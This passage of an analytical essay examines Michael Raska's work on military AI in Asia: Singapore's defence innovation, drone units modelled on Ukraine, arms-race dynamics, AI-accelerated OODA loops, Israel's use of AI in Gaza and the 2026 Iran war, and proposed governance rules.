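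Raska has written about North Korea mainly as a cyber power, and little of that work concerns AI. The two subjects may not stay separate. Leong (2026), the top civil servant in Singapore's defence ministry, said in July 2026 in *Opening Remarks by Permanent Secretary (Defence), Mr Joseph Leong* that one person with access to the latest models can now do in minutes what used to take teams months. He was speaking about cyber and information attacks in general. If he is right, a poor state with skilled hackers stands to gain a lot. Raska's idea of reverse asymmetry could apply to Pyongyang as well as Seoul, since a weaker state can also use technology to offset a richer enemy's strengths.

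### Singapore's way of building military AI

Singapore has a small population. In *How Singapore's Defence Tech Uses Artificial Intelligence and Digital Twins* (2021), published by the Defence Science and Technology Agency (DSTA), the agency's head said that the yearly intake of conscripts was falling and that technology would have to compensate.

Raska (2024), in *Reimagining Defense Innovation*, argues that Singapore's military AI grows out of a wider concern with technology and good management. Planners want systems that meet the forces' future needs and that the country's own network of agencies, laboratories and companies can sustain. In the method he calls "Ops-Tech", soldiers who understand the operational problem work closely with engineers who understand the technology, and both draw on contacts outside the defence sector. Official policy requires the AI to be responsible, reliable,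 robust and safe.

The clearest organisational change came in 2022, when Singapore created the Digital and Intelligence Service as a fourth branch of its armed forces, equal in rank to the army, navy and air force. In a speech published by the defence ministry, MINDEF (2025), the speaker listed using AI across the forces as one of the service's main priorities, and said that Singapore had assumed AI would enter military operations and had asked only how quickly it would do so and how large its role would be.

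Many of Singapore's projects are practical. The defence ministry's June 2022 list (MINDEF, 2022) includes combat management systems for warships and air defence, and the use of AI to detect threats early. The air force has had its own software unit, RSAF Agile Innovation Digital, since 2021. In *Singapore Air Force Uses 'Software As Capability' In Strike Exercise*, Chen Chuanren of Aviation Week describes adaptive software supporting a strike exercise in Idaho. In *New Gen AI tool accelerates workflows across Mindef, SAF* (September 2025), Ng reported on Gaia, a tool that retrieves information and drafts reports for defence staff.

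Singapore's DSTA and national defence laboratories planned to train language models with the French company Mistral AI. A DSTA executive told GovInsider that limited resources made collaboration necessary. Raska sees a risk in relying on others. In *Rethinking Singapore's Defence Innovation in a Multipolar World*, published in the Straits Times, Raska (2025) named export controls and growing techno-nationalism among the country's main difficulties. That October, his *In a world rushing for arms, Singapore must 'outsmart the queue'* added fragmented suppliers and long waits for weapons, and called for a new way of acquiring and developing technology.

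### Drone units run like start-ups

From July 2025, every new recruit in Singapore was to learn to operate drones and defend against them. Raska welcomed this but thought it would not be enough. In *How to Train a Drone Warrior, with Lessons from Ukraine* (2025), a commentary first published in the Straits Times that August, he argues that Singapore also needs specialised units organised more like start-ups than like ordinary infantry units. Engineers, software developers and surveillance specialists would work alongside the drone operators and keep changing the hardware, software and tactics.

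His models are two Ukrainian formations that recruit gamers, programmers and other civilians with technical skills. He reports that the Nemesis Regiment damaged 5,500 targets and destroyed over 1,000 others in more than 11,000 sorties. The targets it hit included about 105 tanks and more than 2,000 artillery systems. Robert Brovdi, a former grain trader, commands the other formation, Magyar's Birds. Raska writes that Brovdi commanded less than 2% of Ukraine's forces but accounted for over a third of confirmed Russian casualties in recent months.

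The figures are impressive but should be read with caution. On Raska's numbers, Nemesis destroyed roughly one target for every eleven sorties, and most of its hits only caused damage. Ukraine also ranks drone units in a league table and gives the best ones priority for supplies. Raska presents this as an incentive to improve. It surely is, but it also gives units a reason to overstate their results. Because successful units get more equipment, a high score partly reflects earlier high scores, so the figures can't separate the benefit of creative people from that of having more drones.

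Raska acknowledges that Russia adapted by other means. A volunteer-run programme produced its first drone controlled through a fibre-optic cable, which ordinary jamming cannot stop, and Russia then used many such drones against rear areas. He thinks Singapore cannot copy Russia or Ukraine, because it lacks Russia's industry and Ukraine's experience of improvising in wartime.

He asks for three reforms:

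- Commanders should accept more risk and let subordinates experiment. This would require changes to officer education, rewards for ideas from below and trials that are safe to fail.
- The armed forces should work more closely with start-ups, universities and foreign technology firms, so that soldiers and developers can revise requirements together.
- The defence establishment should invest in risky technologies, give front-line units places to test prototypes, and shorten the Ops-Tech process that takes an idea into service.

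Raska's 2024 chapter presented Ops-Tech as the strength of Singapore's system, but the last of these reforms, proposed a year later, would streamline it. The two views are compatible, since a process that brings soldiers and engineers together can still be slow. However, Raska doesn't say which projects it delayed or by how long.

The harder problem is getting feedback in peacetime. A Ukrainian crew learns within days whether a new tactic works, because Russian soldiers do their best to defeat it. Singapore's start-up battalions would have to learn from exercises, where the opponents are colleagues and a bad tactic doesn't get anyone killed. Raska points to elite infantry units that already work with unusual independence and to a new group for buying commercial drones quickly, but neither provides the feedback that an enemy does. Good exercises against an opposing force that is free to choose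 its own tactics might provide some of it.

Official language in 2026 is close to Raska's on the need for change. In the same July speech, Leong said that defence organisations must adopt new tools, redesign their operating models and institutions, and make continuous innovation routine. He put more weight on control than Raska does, saying that AI agents are becoming actors in operations but "machines cannot carry responsibility", so people and institutions must. He did not mention drone units or tolerance for failed experiments, though drones were not the main subject of the digital defence symposium he was addressing.

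Accountability and experimentation can conflict. A unit that rewrites its targeting software every night will struggle to show that each version is reliable and safe, as Singapore's policy requires. Raska supports both goals but does not say who would approve the nightly changes.

### Beyond Singapore

Raska has written little about military AI in Indonesia, Vietnam, Malaysia, Thailand or the Philippines. His 2023 volume with Bitzinger has no chapter on a Southeast Asian country, and even *The Very Long Game*, with 25 cases, covers only Singapore from the region. The gap therefore partly reflects a lack of research in the field as a whole.

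A journalist for the trade publication Tech Wire Asia reported in 2023 that most of Southeast Asia lagged behind Singapore and Indonesia in military AI, but did not say what Indonesia's forces were using. Scholars in the region have also begun to study the subject. In *Emerging Military Technologies in the U.S.–China Rivalry*, Aman, Roslam and Krishnan (2026), two of whom are at the National Defence University of Malaysia, examine what the competition means for Southeast Asia's defence landscape.

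In a 2023 article republished by Asia Times, Raska predicted that AI would widen the gap between military "haves" and "have-nots" and make it harder for partners to operate together. By that reasoning, Singapore would find it harder to work with its neighbours as its own systems improved.

Countries can also acquire AI without a domestic industry. In his introduction to *The Very Long Game*, Borchert observes that AI often enters a country inside weapons bought from a partner, a process he calls "learning by procuring". A navy that buys a new patrol drone, for example, may get target recognition with it. Acquiring AI this way makes the buyer dependent on its supplier. RSIS (2025) notes that advanced countries export military AI and influence the standards for its use, which helps them build spheres of influence. For a state that buys from both Washington and Beijing, the choice of supplier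 could also determine whose software its forces can connect to.

### What explains the differences?

In their 2022 commentary, Bitzinger and Raska name funding, existing expertise and commitment from the top as probable causes of success. Writing alone for the Tokyo symposium, Raska kept the first two but replaced commitment from the top with institutional agility. By August 2025 he was arguing that innovation spreads through networks of creative practitioners, not through orders from above.

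Money and expertise matter, since they set China apart from Russia, and Singapore apart from most of its neighbours, but they are not enough. According to Robert Engen's chapter in *The Very Long Game*, Canada is strong in AI research and funding, yet its armed forces are badly placed to use the results because of their structure, history and culture. Taiwan has a thriving technology sector, but Kitsch Liao finds that poor relations between civilians and the defence establishment keep the military from drawing on it.

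The evidence on commitment from the top is mixed. Such commitment helps to explain why South Korea moved ahead of Japan, and China has plenty of it, but Israel is among the leaders even though no single body is in charge of its military AI. Agility fits more of the cases, but like the talent for niche innovation in Raska's book on small states, it is hard to measure separately from success. Waidelich's factors are better in this respect, because anyone can check whether a ministry has test units and numerical targets before knowing how well its AI programme turns out.

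All these comparisons depend on what governments choose to publish. Borchert finds spending the hardest to compare because countries have no agreed definition of military AI and some disclose nothing. Lee warns that China's programme is becoming more opaque. Secrecy can hide failures as well as breakthroughs, so it is no reason to assume that a hidden programme is stronger than the visible one.

China also lacks recent experience of war, so assessments of its concepts must be more speculative, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia and China Look at the Future of War*. Procurement notices can show that the PLA wants a drone swarm and an exercise can show that it has one, but neither can show whether the swarm would still work against an enemy jamming it.

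## Does he think military AI makes war in Asia more likely, and what rules does he propose?

Raska thinks military AI makes crises more likely to get out of control, but he doesn't argue that it makes governments keener to start a war. In his 2020 *PRISM* article, he wrote that East Asia's rivalries and arms competition make war possible but not inevitable. Because nuclear weapons and long-range precision missiles make a large war so dangerous, he expected great powers to compete below that level, with cyberattacks, information campaigns and paramilitary operations in disputed areas. His later work is mainly about speed. As software takes over more of the sensing and deciding, people have less time to notice a mistake and stop.

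### Arms racing and alliances

The brief argument about arms racing builds on Raska's point in his Tokyo symposium chapter that the pressure to find new technology grows as a lead shrinks. A country ten years ahead of its rival can let a new system mature. If it is only one year ahead, it may lose that lead by waiting, so it has a reason to field the system early and with less testing. The rival then has the same reason to hurry.

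In *Israeli Forces Display Power of AI, but it is a Double-edged Sword* (2024), a Straits Times article that RSIS republished, Raska writes that heavy spending on military AI in East Asia will raise the risk of an arms race and of "AI-driven conflicts", but he doesn't explain how an arms race would lead to those conflicts. His 2022 RSIS commentary with Bitzinger gives more concrete reasons why Asian states are arming: great-power competition, the pace of China's build-up, China's boundary-pushing behaviour and doubts about America's commitment to the region. These reasons apply as much to other weapons, such as submarines, as to AI.

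Jinghan Zeng gave a fuller explanation at the RSIS workshop that Seow summarised, describing a security dilemma in which each side's attempt to make itself safer frightens the other. The Obama administration announced its "Third Offset Strategy" in 2014 to preserve America's military lead, and in 2016 the program AlphaGo beat a world champion at the board game Go. Both events alarmed Beijing. Chinese advances then alarmed Washington, whose restrictions gave Beijing another reason to speed up.

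"Arms race" may be the wrong term for this. Paul Scharre of CNAS told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that AI accounts for roughly 1% of the US defence budget, and that America and China are competing over whose organisations can adopt the technology. CNAS's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) also disputes the term. Raska could accept this correction, since he studies adoption. A competition to adopt AI can still tempt armed forces to deploy systems too early. Many officials do believe they are in a race. Peter J. Quaranto, writing for the University of Notre Dame's *Peace Policy*, notes that Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, announced a strategy in January to build an "AI-first" force.

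Raska's views on alliances are less settled. In *PRISM* he thought new technology might bind allies more closely, because they would need to share it and make their systems compatible. In the Tokyo chapter he says the AI wave calls alliance relationships into question, without elaborating. By 2023 he predicted that uneven adoption would make it harder for partners to operate together. Both effects are possible, since common standards would bring together the allies who can afford them and exclude the rest. But these are predictions, and a worked example, such as American and South Korean networks failing to exchange targeting data, would make the point much stronger.

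Other writers link military AI to the outbreak of war more directly. *Strategic Alignment or Sovereign AI*, a paper on AI and Asia-Pacific security, applies the old idea in security studies that crises escalate more easily when attacking is easier than defending. If AI favours the attacker, it weakens strategic stability, the condition in which rivals have little incentive to strike first or to race for new weapons. But Anthony King, whose doubts about drone swarms came up earlier, thinks scholars are wrong to assume that swarms help the attacker.

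Abdul Rahman (2025), in *AI in Defence*, draws on the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, when both countries sent drones across the border without risking pilots and AI-generated videos spread false accounts. He argues that such weapons make it politically easier to use force, so small strikes may become routine and one may escalate. His argument bears more directly than the others on whether war becomes more likely in Asia.

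### Boyd's loop

Raska's own account of escalation starts with the OODA loop. John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel who had flown F-86 fighters in Korea, divided a pilot's decisions into four repeated steps: observe, orient, decide and act. The pilot sees an aircraft, works out what it is and what it is trying to do, chooses a manoeuvre and carries it out. This changes the situation, so he starts again. If he completes the cycle faster than his opponent, the opponent ends up responding to a situation that has already changed.

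Boyd kept revising the idea until the mid-1990s. In *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making* (April 2025), a policy note for GC REAIM, Raska stresses that Boyd came to care most about orientation. People orient themselves using their culture, training and experience as well as what they have just seen. The greatest advantage therefore comes from disrupting an opponent's understanding, so that his uncertainty turns into confusion and panic.

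Critics doubt that the loop works outside a cockpit. Daniels (2021), in *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*, points out that Boyd designed it for a duel between two similar pilots. An army has thousands of people in separate loops running at different speeds, and a mistake in one feeds into the others. Daniels also argues that a quick decision may be worse than a well-timed one, because a force that rushes through its own loop can lose track of what the enemy is doing.

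Raska answers that Boyd himself extended the OODA loop to strategy and never thought speed was enough. Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, defends Boyd similarly, saying that Boyd meant the loop as an analogy for how commanders think and adapt, not as a theory of victory. This defence is reasonable, but it also makes the loop less useful for showing that faster machines will win wars, because an analogy can't prove that.

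### Missile defence in three stages

In the policy note, Raska divides the loop's development into a human-driven past, a technology-augmented present and an AI-driven future. His examples for the first stage are fighter pilots over Korea and Vietnam, who relied on their eyes, early-warning radar and limited radio, but missile defence illustrates what changes between the stages.

A human air-defence crew would have worked in much the same way. An operator sees a trace on a radar screen and decides whether it is hostile, based on its speed and course and what he knows of the day's flights. He reports to a commander, who gives the order to fire. People do all the interpreting, and the chain of command slows them down.

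In the technology-augmented stage, software combines data from satellites and several radars, predicts where each missile will land and recommends an interceptor. Raska describes this stage as partly automated when time is short. In his April 2024 article, he credits such algorithms with split-second decisions when Iran launched over 300 drones and missiles at Israel that month. They helped assign targets to Israel's Arrow, David's Sling and Iron Dome systems. (American, British, French and Jordanian forces also took part in the defence, and Raska doesn't separate their contribution from the software's.) A person may still approve or stop a launch, but has only seconds to decide and sees the situation as the software has interpreted it.

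The AI-driven stage removes even that check in the fastest engagements. In *Will AI-Driven "Super-OODA Loops" Revolutionise Military Strategy and Operations?*, a January 2025 RSIS commentary, Raska expects that within the next two decades AI systems will intercept hypersonic missiles under pre-set protocols, bypassing the usual human oversight. In the policy note, he says that people may be left to define the mission and supervise it at a strategic level.

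People therefore decide what counts as a threat months beforehand, when they write the system's rules, without knowing the situation in which it will apply them. This may be justified for missile defence, because a city could be destroyed while a person was still deciding whether to fire. Even so, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The approach is harder to justify when the same design spreads from interceptors to weapons that strike first.

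### Why orientation matters most

Suppose a warning system reports five incoming nuclear missiles. The system can observe the number, but it takes a wider understanding of the world to find it odd that an enemy would start a nuclear war with so few. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet duty officer, reasoned in roughly this way in 1983 and correctly judged a warning to be false. A model trained on past data might not learn to do the same, because there are no past nuclear wars for it to learn from.

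Raska fears that handing orientation to opaque software will produce systems that work well in controlled conditions but fail in unexpected ones. Johnson goes further, arguing that AI cannot safely replace people in understanding a strategic situation, or even reliably help them understand it. He also doubts that keeping AI at the tactical level would contain the problem, because a small unit's decisions can have strategic consequences.

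Raska calls one result of this the "digital fog of war". Commanders have plenty of information, but several AI systems of varying reliability have already filtered and interpreted it, and nobody has time to check their output. Clausewitz's fog, by contrast, came from having too little information. An AI specialist Raska interviewed in Singapore told him that analysts also point their sensors at whatever they already believe is important, so the new data tends to confirm what they thought.

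Raska uses the term for at least two problems, which makes the fog harder to measure. Two systems may give conflicting accounts of an event, or one system may give a confident account that nobody can explain. The first problem requires better data checks, and the second requires software whose reasoning people can inspect.

An enemy can use adversarial machine learning to create confusion deliberately, designing false data that makes a model reach the wrong conclusion. For example, an attacker might disguise a few lorries so that image-recognition software classes them as missile launchers. If the software reports a deployment and a planning system recommends a strike, a human who sees only the recommendation has little reason to suspect the lorries. In the Tokyo chapter, Raska suggests that such deception might be more disruptive than AI itself. In the policy note, he warns that it could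 cause targeting errors and unintended escalation. Boyd wanted to confuse the enemy's orientation, which may be easier when the enemy has automated it.

The evidence that military AI causes escalation is suggestive at best. Daniels cites a 2020 RAND wargame in which widespread AI and autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation, partly because machines were worse than people at responding to an opponent's signals to de-escalate. A wargame can show how escalation might happen, but not how often it would. The discussion of regional stability at the 2026 RSIS workshop also included the view that AI can make forces more effective without necessarily upsetting deterrence.

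Faster warning could also cause trouble even when the software is right. In *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), an RSIS commentary, Dennis Phua gives the example of China's May 2024 exercises around Taiwan, which might have been a political signal, a threat or preparation for war. A government that gets an early and accurate warning may raise its readiness before it knows which. Its opponent sees the ships move and reacts, and soon each side is responding to the other's precautions. Raska worries mostly about machines that mislead people or displace them, but the crisis Phua describes can happen without either, so it is harder to prevent with better software.

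### Two versions of the "Super-OODA" loop

Raska's January 2025 commentary is more hopeful than the April note. He opens with critics' claim that AI cannot reliably support human understanding of a strategic situation, which is nearly the same as Johnson's claim. He responds by asking whether AI could make operations faster, more accurate and more adaptable than anyone had imagined. As evidence, he cites Ukraine, where he says AI can search drone footage in seconds, a task that would take people hours.

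That doesn't answer Johnson, though it is a good reply to anyone who thinks AI is useless in war. Finding a tank in a video is observation, with perhaps a little orientation. Working out why the tank is there, and what the enemy will do if someone destroys it, is a different task.

The two texts mostly agree. In both, Raska forecasts squadrons of uncrewed combat aircraft that outmanoeuvre an enemy before it can react, and warns about false data. The texts differ on orientation. In January, Raska presented machine learning as a way to improve it, and saw the dangers as mainly civilian deaths, hacking and unclear responsibility. In April, he cited Johnson with approval and treated the loss of human orientation as a central danger. He also explained that "super" implied no praise and conceded that the concept was still largely theoretical. The April version is more careful and better reflects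 what Boyd thought mattered.

### Israel, Gaza and the 2026 Iran war

Raska draws his main evidence for both the power and the limits of this technology from Israel. In *The Myth of a Technology Shield* (2023), written just after the Hamas attack of 7 October, he calls it a "perennial illusion" that superior technology deters weaker enemies. He argues that Israel's leaders assumed Hamas could not get past the advanced sensors along the Gaza border, but Hamas got through by combining rockets and cheap drones with brute force. This was a failure of orientation, though he didn't yet use the word. More sensors would not have helped, because Israel would have interpreted the extra data using the same wrong assumption.

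In Raska's April 2024 article, "double-edged sword" refers to the contrast between using AI for air defence and using it for targeting. The Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call had reported that Israel's military used an AI system called Lavender to identify people to bomb in Gaza, with minimal human oversight. The military denied this and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. Raska reports both accounts without choosing between them. He concludes that armed forces need to balance autonomy with oversight, and observes that Israel prefers its own ethical guidelines to international rules that might limit it.

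Later writers have been less cautious. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* finds that the evidence suggests the IDF sought speed more than accuracy. Csernatoni (2026), in *The Fog of AI War*, cites reports that analysts spent an average of twenty seconds on each of Lavender's recommendations, largely to confirm that the target was male. If those reports are right, a human was formally in control but exercised almost no judgment. In the policy note, written a year after the first reports on Lavender, Raska makes the general point that operators may be unable to check a machine's reasoning in real time.

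The 2026 war with Iran further tested his ideas. Csernatoni reports that Israeli command systems coordinated interceptions across American THAAD batteries, Aegis warships and Israel's own launchers, choosing which would fire at each missile so as not to waste interceptors. This is Raska's technology-augmented stage on a larger scale than in 2024, and she accepts that it saves lives. The United States used its LUCAS attack drone in combat for the first time, and reportedly used large language models to process satellite images, assess intercepted signals and run battle simulations. She argues that people had less time to question the results, and describes a fog caused by too much information, almost exactly as Raska had a year earlier.

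The Iran war supports his account of how AI changes decisions, at least on Csernatoni's evidence, but it offers much less support for his fears about escalation. She doesn't describe a case in which an algorithm widened the war or false data fed to one led to a strike. Iran was also a much weaker opponent than China would be. Two forces with equally fast systems, each trying to deceive the other's, might behave very differently.

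### Four recommendations

Raska ends the policy note with four recommendations for GC REAIM and others who govern military AI:

1. **Military education.** Armed forces should teach officers about AI, the risks of algorithms and working in teams with machines. Future commanders should be able to question what a system tells them, manage escalation and use strategic judgment under severe time pressure.
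2. **Accountability.** There should be clear, enforceable responsibility for every output of an AI-enabled decision system. Humans should remain accountable across all four phases of the loop, and commanders must be able to question and override recommendations.
3. **Protection from manipulation.** Governance frameworks should require resilient design, including adversarial testing, checks on data and "cognitive security protocols".
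4. **International norms.** Rules should extend beyond autonomous weapons to the AI-driven networks that handle command, communications, intelligence and surveillance. They should deal with the transparency of algorithms, the management of escalation, and verification.

The fourth proposal is the most original because it would regulate software that influences human decisions. A treaty that banned only weapons without human control would not cover Lavender, since a person approved each strike. Compliance with Raska's rules would be very hard to verify, though. Inspectors can count missile silos in satellite images, but a government could change a targeting model overnight, and few would let a rival examine one.

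Raska's second rule sets no minimum time for review, and the power to override a machine is of little use to someone with twenty seconds to act. Csernatoni wants some targeting cycles to stay slow, and would treat the pause that lets a person properly evaluate a recommendation as a strategic asset. Phua suggests asking, before any response to an AI warning, whether the response would be visible to others, reversible, hard to back out of, or likely to narrow later choices. A ministry could write either idea into its procedures more easily than a general duty of accountability.

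The note gives Raska's views, not the commission's. GC REAIM's own report, "Responsible by Design", followed in September 2025 and also recommends building in responsibility throughout a system's life. Singapore endorsed both the REAIM initiative and an American-led declaration on military AI in 2023, but neither the United States nor China signed the declaration that closed the REAIM summit in Spain in February 2026. Zhang Qiaochu of the European University Institute told the RSIS workshop that China's foreign ministry wants to look responsible while its defence ministry resists talks on military AI arms control. China prefers flexible, non-binding arrangements. The United States has also been moving away from restraint. Csernatoni recounts how the Pentagon designated the AI company Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company insisted on guardrails against the use of its models for fully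 autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance.

In a joint statement adopted in February 2025, the defence ministers of ASEAN, Southeast Asia's regional bloc, called for "collective AI knowledge and capacity" and encouraged existing expert groups to take up the subject. These easier steps overlap with Raska's first recommendation but hardly address the other three. Abdul Rahman's suggested next steps include advance notice of drone deployments near maritime borders and a regional consensus on the minimum level of human oversight. Advance notice looks more achievable because a neighbouring country can check it by watching the border, without inspecting software.
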